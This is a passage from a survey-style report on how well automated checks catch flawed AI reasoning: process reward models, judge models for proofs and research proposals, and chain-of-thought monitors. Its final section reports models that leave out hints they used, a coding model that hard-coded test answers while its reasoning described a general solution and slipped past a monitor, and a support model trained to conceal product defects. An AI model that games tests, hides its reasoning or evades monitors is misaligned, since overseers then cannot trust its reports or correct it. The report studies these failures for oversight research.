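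No rule for combining step scores can use a score for a missing step. A trace that skips a necessary argument may contain only well-scored steps, and if the scores are multiplied, the omission can even raise the trace's score because there is one fewer number to multiply. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) tested this by deleting a step from a recorded trace and entering the shortened version among 32 candidate solutions. Across 14 combinations of PRM and benchmark, the deletion changed the winning candidate more often under the product than under the geometric mean, which corrects for length, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. For the Qwen PRM, the difference was only one or two points, too small to be statistically clear.

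Final-answer accuracy would not reveal such differences. With the Qwen PRM's scores on 500 competition problems, the two rules picked different traces for 216 of them, yet their answers were correct almost equally often (74.4% and 73.8%).

### Scores and written critiques

The PRMs described so far are scoring models, also called discriminative models. Developers typically build them by replacing the part of a language model that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number. A generative PRM first writes a critique of the step, then gives a verdict. It can still produce a score, commonly the probability it assigns to "yes" relative to "no" when asked whether the step is correct. Ordinary language models can do the same job with a suitable prompt, so there is no sharp distinction between generative PRMs and judge models.

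A written critique gives the model room to recalculate, and a person can read it. But it may do little more than justify a verdict the model was already inclined to give. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines critiques by Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model. In one case, the solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, and the critique restated the step and accepted it without redoing the arithmetic. When the researchers changed the model's internal state just before each paragraph of the critique, pushing it towards rejection, the model did the arithmetic and found this mistake. Pushing it the other way made it more lenient, which suggests that the model's inclination to accept or reject forms at least partly before it writes the paragraph.

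### Hard2Verify

ProcessBench mostly contains problems with a single short answer, and weak or middling models wrote the solutions. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, October 2025) is a harder test. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. After filtering, 200 solutions with 1,860 steps remained, and 78.5% of the solutions answered open-ended questions.

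Fifty-two annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, graded every step. Three rounds of review followed, and the process took more than 500 hours. The annotators judged 1,080 steps correct and 780 incorrect. They counted a step as incorrect if it was false, lacked adequate support or depended on an earlier mistake. By this standard, only 42 of the 200 solutions were entirely sound.

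Pandit and colleagues tested 23 prompted language models and six PRMs as verifiers. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best PRM on ProcessBench, scored 78.3 on that benchmark but 37.3 in their test, which used the same task of finding the first error. The weaker language models marked nearly every step correct. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98% of the correct steps and 90% of the incorrect ones, while GPT-5, the strongest language model, accepted 94% of the correct steps and 21% of the incorrect ones.

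The errors that got through included real gaps in proofs. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality held at a single point and then treated it as true for all values. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, one of the better open verifiers, accepted the step without flagging the gap.

The drop to 37.3 overstates how many faulty solutions the Qwen PRM would let through, because the task requires identifying the first error. In an oversight stack, flagging the wrong step still stops the trace. The PRM identified the first error in only 28% of the faulty solutions but flagged at least one step in 78% of them, so it would let 22% through. It also rejected 44% of the sound solutions.

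The published percentages imply that the PRM was tested on 100 of the 200 solutions, 82 faulty and 18 sound. The researchers tuned an acceptance threshold for each PRM, presumably on the other 100. The PRM accepted 18 of the faulty solutions and 10 of the sound ones, so 64% of the solutions it accepted were faulty. GPT-5, tested on all 200, accepted 10 faulty and 36 sound solutions, so 22% of those it accepted were faulty. The PRM's false alarm rate is very uncertain because it is based on only 18 sound solutions.

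Results from 2026 show progress among smaller and cheaper verifiers but little among the strongest. On the first-error task, where GPT-5 had scored 69.7, Zhou and colleagues raised the score of FARE-20B, a language model fine-tuned as an evaluator, from 41.5 to 51.1 by adjusting its internal state. On the easier task of labelling every step, GPT-5 had scored 85.8, and *Reasoning Jury* reports 85.3 for the newer GPT-5.4 with the same prompt. With the paper's own prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and a panel of three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 82.3. These verifiers are all language models that write out their assessments, so the results do not show whether scoring PRMs have improved.

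### Changing only the form of a trace

A good PRM should give about the same score to two traces that make the same argument in different ways. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 4,687 traces for about 1,000 mathematics problems. Roughly half of the traces contained a deliberately inserted error. The study changed the form of each trace in three ways: adding redundant restatements, reordering steps that did not depend on each other, and inserting phrases such as "clearly".

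They measured how well scores correlated with the correctness of the final answer before and after each change, and counted the traces whose scores rose by more than 10%. The table covers the first two changes for five PRMs and for a small language model, Llama-3-8B, prompted as a critic.

| Model | Original correlation | Fall after restatements | Fall after reordering | Traces gaining over 10%, restatements | Traces gaining over 10%, reordering |
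|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3-8B critic | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | not reported | not reported |

The PRMs differ in what affects them most. RLHFlow looks robust only because its scores had little to do with correctness even before the changes. Confident phrases had a smaller effect, lowering the correlation by at most 0.020, although the Qwen model's scores still rose by over 10% for 13.9% of traces.

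If a PRM averages step scores, restatements that score above the mean raise the result. Adding m restatements with mean score s to k steps with mean score r changes the average by m(s − r)/(k + m). The first trace in the earlier table, which contains one clear error, has a mean of 0.775. Adding four restatements scored at 0.95 raises it to about 0.86 without correcting the error. Training a model to maximise PRM scores can therefore reward this kind of padding.

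The reordering results are less certain than the others. Three annotators checked a sample of 500 altered traces and found that 11.3% of the reordered ones no longer made sense. Shihab and colleagues say they removed invalid traces, but people checked only the sample, so some broken ones probably remain. A PRM should score those differently. The study also measures only scores, not whether traces are accepted, and a higher score creates a residual failure only when it raises a faulty trace above the acceptance threshold.

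Unusual form can also make a verifier reject sound work. *Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) tested three prompted language models, not PRMs, on solutions to equations as simple as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. A standard solution begins by moving the x terms to one side, while an altered one might first double both sides, which is unnecessary but valid. Other alterations included adding the same term to both sides, or squaring both sides and then checking the candidate solutions. An exact program verified every trace.

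| Model | Valid standard traces rejected | Valid altered traces rejected | Altered traces with a wrong answer rejected | Altered traces with a right answer but a false step rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.7% | 75.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.1% | 83.9% | 68.1% | 73.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 7.8% | 85.3% | 91.4% | 84.2% |

The models rejected 76% to 85% of the valid altered traces. They rejected the invalid ones about as often, so their verdicts on unfamiliar solutions carried almost no information about validity. Two of the three models rejected valid traces more often than invalid ones, but that difference may not be real, because the study counts malformed output as a wrong verdict, which lowers the rejection rate for invalid traces and raises it for valid ones. The results come from one narrow kind of problem, but the equations are so easy that difficulty can't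 explain the failure.

### Misses and false alarms in a stack

Developers can often reduce misses by making a verifier stricter, but the verifier then usually rejects more sound work. On Hard2Verify, Zhou and colleagues prompted Qwen3-8B to be more critical. It then found the first error in 18.0% of faulty solutions, up from 12.8%, but accepted 78.6% of sound solutions, down from 94.0%.

A check with miss rate m and false alarm rate a multiplies the ratio of faulty to sound traces by m/(1 − a). A factor of 1 means the check discards traces without lowering the proportion of faulty ones among those that remain. On whole Hard2Verify solutions, the factor is about 0.07 for GPT-5 and 0.40 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B.

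The factor can change greatly with the style of the solution. For GPT-OSS 20B it was about 0.02 on standard solutions to the equations, which makes the model an excellent filter for them. On altered solutions it was about 1.15, so the accepted traces were slightly worse than the unfiltered ones, though malformed output may again account for the excess over 1. A developer who tested the model only on standard solutions would miss this. In a stack that rejects a trace if any check flags it, such a layer would also block most valid but unusual reasoning, however well the other checks worked.

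Training a verifier to accept unusual reasoning can make it miss more errors. After Mazdarani and Toxtli fine-tuned Phi-4-Reasoning on labelled traces, it rejected only 2.5% of valid altered traces. But it accepted 65% of altered traces with a wrong answer, up from 9% before fine-tuning, and 49% of those with a right answer but a false step, up from 16%.

The trade-off between catching errors and accepting valid reasoning can be avoided. After fine-tuning on explanations that a stronger model had rewritten, Phi-4 rejected 6.4% of the valid altered traces and missed only 3.1% and 0.3% of the two invalid kinds. Adjusting the internal state of FARE-20B also improved both its error detection and its acceptance of sound solutions. However, the fine-tuned Phi-4 had trained on the same six kinds of alteration that appeared in the test. It was not tested on others, so it may have learned to recognise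 those six templates without becoming better at judging whether a step is valid.

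## Judge models

Judge models need no answer key, tests or formal statement, so they can check work that answer matchers, test suites and proof checkers can't. The errors a judge misses depend on the model, what the prompt contains and how many verdicts the developer collects.

### Setting up a judge

The judge's prompt always contains the problem and the candidate solution, and sometimes a reference answer or grading criteria. A judge with a reference answer can catch a wrong result by comparison, as an answer matcher does, while tolerating differences in notation. It may still miss faulty reasoning. The jury of OpenAI models that accepted most of the faulty security analyses had the reference answers. In deployment there is usually no reference answer, so the judge has to work out what is correct.

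A judge can read the whole trace at once or assess one step per call. A whole-trace judge can assess how the parts fit together, but language models tend to perform worse as their input grows. A step-by-step judge costs more to run and may flag a gap that a later passage closes.

The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same trace, because its output is partly random. A developer can run it several times and accept only the traces that pass every run. An error that the judge detects half the time then survives eight runs with probability 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, but an error that it never detects survives any number of runs. Each added run makes it more likely that a sound trace is rejected, so a developer may prefer to take a majority vote across runs. A developer can also use a panel of different models, which the section "How far real checks make the same errors" covers.

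### The pull of a plausible solution

A judge usually reads the candidate's argument before working anything out itself, and a fluent argument can shape its assessment. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) describes two ways this happened when the open model GPT-OSS-120B judged flawed olympiad proofs. One proof combined inequalities in an invalid way, and the judge repeated the faulty reasoning and declared it valid. Another left out necessary cases, and the judge invented the missing justification instead of reporting the gap. Both failures were common in all the models examined.

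One of their prompts, Proof Repair, uses the second failure. It tells the judge to look for changes that would make the proof correct, and to reject the proof if it needs any. The judge still supplies the missing argument, but this now counts against the proof.

Another remedy is to have the judge solve the problem before it reads the candidate. The candidate's mistakes then can't influence the judge's solution, and a disagreement between the two answers is a warning sign. However, the judge's answer can also be wrong, so a judge that only compared answers would reject right answers when its own was wrong and accept wrong answers that matched its own. It would also miss the false step in the violin trace, which has a right answer, so the judge still needs to read the reasoning.

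The evidence on having judges solve the problem first is indirect. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that judges without a reference answer often worked out their own solution to compare with the candidate's, which they had already seen. On hard problems, 39.1% of the judges' wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution.

A second experiment suggests how much a correct solution could help. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o3 a correct and a flawed solution, labelled as such, and asked it to describe the first error. In 78.5% of cases involving graduate-level science questions, o3 identified the error that experts had planted, compared with 69.1% for the best model working without the correct solution. Some of the gain may come from telling o3 that the solution was flawed. Even with that help, o3 failed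 to identify the right error about a fifth of the time.

### Hard problems and strong generators

Zhou, Xu and colleagues measured how a judge's errors depend on the problem, on the model that wrote the solution (the generator) and on the judge itself. They used 14 open models and GPT-4o, each as both generator and judge, on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. They defined a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it in 64 attempts each.

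Judges raised more false alarms on hard problems, rejecting a larger share of right answers than they did on easy ones. The share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty.

The miss rate depended on which model generated the answers. In this study, Qwen2.5-72B missed 32% of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, which is the rise Gupta and Joshi cite. Weak generators often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, while strong generators are more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

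A better generator therefore doesn't always lead to fewer residual failures. Suppose the weak model is wrong on half of all problems and the strong one on a fifth. At those miss rates, the judge would accept 16 wrong answers per 100 problems from the weak model and about 17 from the strong one.

On problems of medium difficulty, a judge's balanced accuracy rose steadily with its own ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, which the models solved 10% to 30% of the time, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, and on hard verbal reasoning problems the judges did worse than chance. GPT-4o was little better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B at filtering a strong generator's solutions.

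The models in this study are well behind those of late 2026, so its figures are out of date. However, Zhou, Xu and colleagues also found the effect of generator strength when they tested reasoning models. The study took the final answer as the ground truth, so its miss rates leave out every trace with a right answer but a false step.

### Small and large models as proof judges

Olympiad proofs are a harder test because the judge has to assess the argument itself. Naik and colleagues tested six models as judges of AI-written proofs that humans had graded. Two were frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four were open models with 20 to 122 billion parameters. The proofs came from three datasets, and the judges had no reference solution. In the two datasets with marks from 0 to 7, only a 7 counted as correct.

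Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting. Most of the gap came from misses. The open models' miss rates were 13.3 percentage points higher on average, while the two groups' false alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. The open models were also less consistent, as their share of proofs that received the same verdict in three identical runs was up to 25 points lower.

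The prompt sometimes mattered more than the model. Naik and colleagues compared an open-ended prompt, a points-based prompt and a prompt that required strict step-by-step checking. The strict prompt brought the miss rate of most models close to zero, but only by making them reject many correct proofs. It lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort by 27.3 points. The researchers suggest that a judge working step by step may overlook how the proof as a whole resolves an apparent local problem.

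They then had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, search for prompts that would help GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. It produced 12 prompts with different approaches, such as testing each lemma against simple counterexamples or looking for conclusions that don't follow. For 137 of the proofs, at least one prompt led the model to the annotated error. The strictest prompt, "Extreme Skeptic", did so for 108. GPT-5 Mini had annotated the errors with the help of a correct proof and a marking scheme, and the researchers checked only 15 of its annotations.

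The small model could therefore detect nearly all of these errors when a prompt directed it to them. But some of the prompts rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, so one rejection isn't enough to fail a proof. For practical use, Naik and colleagues built a different set of 12 calls, five with a general grading prompt and seven with specialised ones, and accepted a proof if at least eight calls approved it. On the ProofBench dataset, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. It then scored higher than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

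Naik and colleagues conclude that proof checking doesn't need frontier models. But they compare twelve calls to a small model with one call to a large model, so their results don't show that the two are equally capable. A balanced accuracy of 85% means that the miss rate and the false alarm rate average 15%, which is high for what may be the only check of the argument itself.

### A test on 21 research-level proofs

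*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested judges on AI-written proofs from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own research. Experts had found 11 of the proofs valid and 10 invalid. To get credit for an invalid proof, a judge had to reject it and point to a step that was wrong.

Sun's own method is an agent that splits the proof into steps and tries to write out each one in full. For each step, it lists what comes from the proof itself, what comes from the literature, and what is routine background. It must have a proof or a precise citation for every outside result and check that the result applies. It marks a step as flawed only if it can state a specific error, which it then re-examines. It accepts the proof if it has verified every step, and rejects it if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress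 in five consecutive rounds.

The table compares the agent with three simpler set-ups, averaged over three runs. GPT-5.4 and Codex 5.4 are OpenAI models.

| Method | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Total correct (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 7.67 | 8.33 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 8 | 7.33 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
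| Step-level agent | 10 | 8 | 18 |

One invalid proof got past all three simpler methods in every run. Sun attributes such misses to false claims about unfamiliar mathematics presented in a rigorous-looking form. The agent rejected all ten invalid proofs but failed to verify three valid ones, because they relied on unstated conventions. In two of these, the proof divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix that the problem described as positive semi-definite. Such a matrix may have zeros on its diagonal, but specialists would assume the entries are positive.

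Ten invalid proofs are too few to establish a low miss rate. A method that misses one invalid proof in ten would still reject all ten about 35% of the time. The agent's advantage over the whole-proof Codex judge is also uncertain because it comes from only two proofs. If the two methods were equally good, both proofs would favour the agent one time in four. Repeating the test three times shows that the verdicts are fairly stable, but it adds no new proofs. In total score, the agent only ties with sentence-by-sentence reading, so the test can't separate the benefit of its elaborate record-keeping from the benefit of reading in small pieces.

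When Sun asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps", it judged all 21 proofs correctly in a single pass, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Sun suspects that Gemini had seen First Proof material in training. The wording of the prompt may also have helped, as it did for Naik and colleagues.

### Rewriting a proof into modules

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) also divides the proof, but first uses a language model to rewrite it as modules in ordinary language, each with its premises, its conclusion and a proof of that conclusion. Another model call compares the rewritten version with the original and corrects discrepancies, because a rewrite that repaired an error would hide it from the judge. The judge then checks one module at a time, with access to the module's premises and the statements of any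 earlier results it uses, but not the rest of the proof. A final call decides which objections are serious.

An early result in one olympiad solution was that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, but the set could contain 2 and −3. The judge caught the error when the early result was written out next to the lemma.

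The gains were larger on longer and harder proofs. On Hard2Verify, the competition benchmark from the previous section, the modular method and an ordinary judge each found about 90% of the false steps after eight runs, but the modular method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. Barkallah and colleagues also collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. The modular method found more of these errors, though both methods missed roughly 40% after eight runs. Both tests used GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, as the judge.

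A third test used 16 solutions from First Proof's second round, in which referees had identified 24 errors. With GPT-5.5, one run of the modular method found 66% of the errors, against 54% for the ordinary judge, a difference of about three errors. The two methods' objections were justified about equally often. More runs raised the modular method's share to 71% but barely helped the ordinary judge, so it kept missing most of the errors it had missed in the first run.

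These figures count errors found, so they aren't miss rates for whole proofs. The judge rejects a proof with three errors if it finds any one of them. The 16 solutions were relatively clear cases, because Barkallah and colleagues kept only those on which the referees agreed. Only three of the solutions were sound, which is too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

### Medicine, law and other fields

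*FindTheFlaws* extends the question beyond mathematics. Recchia and colleagues collected solutions that experts had marked as correct or flawed, and measured separately whether a model recognised that a solution was flawed and whether it named the actual flaw. The table gives the best model's results in six settings. The F1 score combines the share of sound work that the model accepts with the share of accepted work that is sound. The models judged individual sentences in the sets on law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language with a grammar based on logic.

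| Field | Recognising flawed work (F1) | Flaws named, best model | Flaws named, human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.937 | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.970 | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| The same, with a right verdict for wrong reasons | not measured | 40.1% | 26.4% |
| US law | 0.901 | 81.9% | 58.7% |
| Lojban | 0.903 | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Surgery | 0.936 | 81.9% | 84.6% |

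The judges scored lowest on arguments that reach the right verdict about a program but misdescribe what is wrong with it, which resemble the hidden errors that answer matchers let through. They failed to name the flaw in 60% of these arguments. The experts did even worse, which suggests that some of the reference descriptions are disputable.

A judge can reject a flawed solution without knowing what is wrong with it. On the graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o told sound from flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini but correctly identified fewer of the flaws. A rejection for the wrong reason still blocks the solution, but it is weaker evidence that the judge would catch the same flaw elsewhere. The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and a Claude model decided whether each description of a flaw matched the experts'.

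### Judging research proposals

Research proposals have no correct answer to compare with, and experts often disagree about them. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. *TASTE* keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. It estimates that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time.

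The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. If those preferences are treated as correct, its selection error was 40%, against 23% for people. Almost all the models that Baig and colleagues tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. Fable 5's agreement was higher, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it agreed with the researchers on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models judging two answers to the same question give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

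Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the top models on general benchmarks for AI agents. With 92 pairs, guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 19 times in 20, so differences between models within that range mean little.

It is debatable how much this reflects poor judgment. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models could form a considered opinion, because the researchers had little time per proposal and the models had few tokens and no web search.

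Judges of proposals can also be far too lenient. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' and experts' judgements of whether research proposals are sound. With a standard prompt, Llama-3.3-70B accepted every sound proposal but recognised only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A more aggressive prompt raised that to 55.6% but lowered its acceptance of sound proposals to 74.4%. With the aggressive prompt, the ratio of unsound to sound proposals was about 40% lower among accepted proposals than in the full set, compared with only 5% lower with the standard prompt.

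### Preference for a model's own output

Developers often use the same model to generate work and to judge it, which is a problem if models favour their own work. Zhou, Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lu and others in which judging worked particularly well when the generator and judge came from different model families, made by different developers. That would fit with judges being too lenient on work from their own family.

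Other evidence suggests that self-preference is only part of the problem. Models that solve problems well also tend to judge answers well, so a strong model that prefers its own answer may be right. In *TASTE*, the judges did poorly even though the same model wrote both proposals in every pair, so self-preference could not favour either one.

Self-preference is also easy to confuse with the strength of the generator. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B missed far more errors from Qwen3-32B, which belongs to its own family, than from Llama-3.1-8B. But nearly all 15 judges missed more errors from stronger generators, whatever the family, so strength probably explains most of the difference. To isolate self-preference, a developer would need to compare how often a judge accepts its own faulty traces with how often it accepts faulty traces from other models of similar ability on the same problems.

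## Monitors that read a model's reasoning

The checks described so far test whether an answer or a step is correct. A monitor checks for signs that the stated reasoning did not produce the answer, or that the model is pursuing something other than its task. Either problem can occur even when the answer is correct.

*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the profit on an item bought for $40 and sold for $55. The model writes 55 − 40 = 10, adds an unexplained "$5 adjustment" and answers $15. An answer matcher passes this because $15 is correct. A PRM or a judge should catch the subtraction error. A monitor should flag the adjustment, which has no source in the problem and is exactly the amount needed to reach $15. This suggests that the model had settled on the answer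 before it wrote the steps.

Monitors miss problems in three ways. The reasoning trace may lack the evidence, the monitor may read the evidence without recognising it, or the monitor may return no usable signal because it crashed, abstained or never received the trace. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) adds an intermediate case, in which the trace contains the evidence in a form that people and other models can't easily follow.

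### Changing a step or an input

Researchers call a trace faithful if the steps in it led the model to its answer. They test this by changing something and seeing whether the answer changes.

In the profit problem, a researcher could edit the first line to 55 − 40 = 12, leave the $5 adjustment in place and let the model finish. If the model answers $17, its answer depends on the written steps. If it still answers $15, its answer probably doesn't depend on them, although the model may instead have corrected the edited line.

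Changing the input can reveal an influence that the trace leaves out. Suppose the prompt had also contained a note that a colleague got $15. The researcher deletes the note and reruns the model. If the answer changes to $10, the note was affecting the answer, and a trace that doesn't mention it left out a cause. A model's output varies from run to run, so both tests need repeating before a changed answer is strong evidence. Neither test shows that the reasoning is sound, because a model that answers $17 is following written steps that are wrong.

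Anwar and colleagues ran a version of the step test on two open OpenAI models. They cut each trace off at successive points, had the model finish it many times from each point, and estimated how likely the model was to reach the trace's original final answer. They counted a passage as consequential if, with at least 95% certainty, adding it changed that probability by more than 10 percentage points. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, 41.9% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces contained such a passage. On ethical questions with two possible answers, 15.0% of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B's traces did, or 24.0% when the prompt nudged the model towards one answer.

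In most traces, no single passage moved the answer much. The reasoning may still have mattered, because many small shifts can add up, and the same argument may appear twice in a trace, so that neither instance is decisive. But a monitor looking for the sentence that settled the answer would often fail because no such sentence exists.

### Hints that models use and don't mention

Most published figures on faithfulness come from the input test. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint pointing to one of the options. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

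*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the best-known study, which Chen and others at Anthropic published in 2025. The study used six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not evidence of a complete one. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

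Young repeated the design with 12 open models and 498 questions. The 41,832 runs correspond to one plain run and six hinted runs per question for each model. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Hints that appealed to the user's own opinion had one of the lowest acknowledgement rates among the hint types, 53.9%.

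These rates also depend on how researchers count an acknowledgement. In earlier work, Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely above chance. Some of the difference between the 2025 figures and the newer ones may therefore come from the use of different classifiers.

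An average over different hints can also hide a serious gap. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If an unacknowledged helpful hint leads to the right answer, the reasoning monitor and an answer matcher both pass the trace, and neither shows that the model did not work the answer out.

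### When the evidence has to be in the trace

Picking the option that a hint points to takes no reasoning, so a model can do it without writing anything down. Misbehaviour that requires long planning may be different. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by some 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and research institutes, base their case for monitoring on this difference. ("Chain of thought" is another name for a reasoning trace.)

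One argument for monitoring a model's written reasoning starts from the transformer, the architecture of nearly all leading language models. A transformer processes each word through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only upwards through the stack. To build on a late layer's result, the model has to write something down and read it back. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text. Because models learn from human writing, they normally use the text in ways that people can understand.

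Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity to reason in writing from a propensity to do so. Models often write things like "Let's hack" when they could have misbehaved without writing it. A monitor can catch these cases, but later models may not do the same. Hint studies test the propensity, because a model can give the hinted answer without working it out. These studies show that models leave out influences on their answers when they can, but they are a poor guide to what a model would reveal while planning something difficult.

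Korbak and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the necessity argument. A hard task guarantees that some of the reasoning appears in the trace, but the incriminating part may be simple enough for the model to do without writing it down. Some dangerous actions may also need little reasoning. A clean trace is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the misbehaviour would have been too hard to carry out without written reasoning.

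That threshold rises as models get better at reasoning internally. Anwar and colleagues write that recent progress in internal reasoning already casts doubt on the future of monitoring. They cite Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when instructed to.

### Measuring monitorability

A reasoning trace can be useful to a monitor without being fully faithful, as long as it reveals the behaviour that matters. Researchers call this property monitorability and measure it in several ways.

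The easiest way to measure whether a model's reasoning can be monitored is to have a language model rate the traces. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses two ratings: legibility, or whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, or whether the trace contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored high on both. The Google DeepMind team describes the method as a measure of default behaviour and recommends separate tests for models that are trying to evade a monitor.

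Anwar and colleagues combined the two ratings into a score from 0 to 4, and GPT-OSS-120B averaged 3.79 on GPQA Diamond. But fewer than half of that model's traces on the same benchmark contained a consequential passage. The rater sees only the text, so a complete and readable argument scores well even if the model wrote it to justify an answer it already had.

Another approach is to calculate how much the trace reveals about the output. Anwar and colleagues sample several traces and outputs for the same prompt, then compare how probable an output is after its own trace with how probable it is on average after all the sampled traces:

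information score = log(probability after its own trace ÷ average probability after all sampled traces) ÷ length of the output.

Suppose a program has a probability of 0.6 after its own trace and almost zero after three others. The average over all four traces is 0.15, so the ratio of 0.6 to the average is 4, and the trace is informative. If the program is equally likely after every trace, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0, so a monitor learns nothing about the output from the trace. A positive score means the trace contains information about the output, though a monitor may still be unable to use it.

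The most direct way to test a monitor is to create known misbehaviour and count how much the monitor catches. Anwar and colleagues did this with two models that had learned in earlier training to hide their intentions. One was a small coding model that had learned to pass visible tests while evading a monitor. Its traces often described a general solution, while its programs hard-coded the expected test results. The other was a customer-support model trained on invented documents about concealing product defects and about a monitor that checked for this. The researchers then trained both models further to raise the information score, while limiting how much the outputs could change for a given trace.

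| Model | Misbehaviour | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, trained to evade | 86.3% of programs | 98.6% | 2.9% |
| Coding, after further training | 26.6% of programs | 62.6% | 3.9% |
| Customer support, trained to conceal | 55.6% of cases with a defect | 60.5% | about 9% |
| Customer support, after further training | 24.5% of cases with a defect | 6.9% | about 1% |

The false alarm rates for customer support are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

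In the first row, the monitor flagged a smaller share of the cheating programs than of the others, so cheating was slightly more common among the programs it passed than in the unfiltered set. This is an extreme case, because the researchers chose a version of the model that concealed its cheating well. The further training reduced the misbehaviour and made the rest easier to detect, but the monitor still missed most of the cheating programs.

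Before this training, the customer-support model denied a defect in only 0.7% of the relevant cases, or about three responses. The monitor missed all three but was still 97.8% accurate. Three cases are far too few to estimate a miss rate.

A trace can also mislead a monitor by looking unsafe when the final answer is safe. In tests with harmful requests, Anwar and colleagues gave monitors the beginning of a trace and had them predict whether the response would be safe. The small reasoning model sometimes wrote a plan to comply and then gave a safe answer. The two text monitors had a balanced accuracy of 60% to 68%, where chance is 50%, while a probe of the model's internal activity did somewhat better. Some of the errors may be unavoidable, since the model may not have settled on a response at that point in the trace.

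### A proposed score for silent failures

Shukla and colleagues propose to turn the step test into a routine check for "silent" failures, their term for right answers with invalid reasoning. Their Reasoning-Answer Faithfulness Score, or RAFS, needs no reference answer. It combines four measurements, each between 0 and 1:

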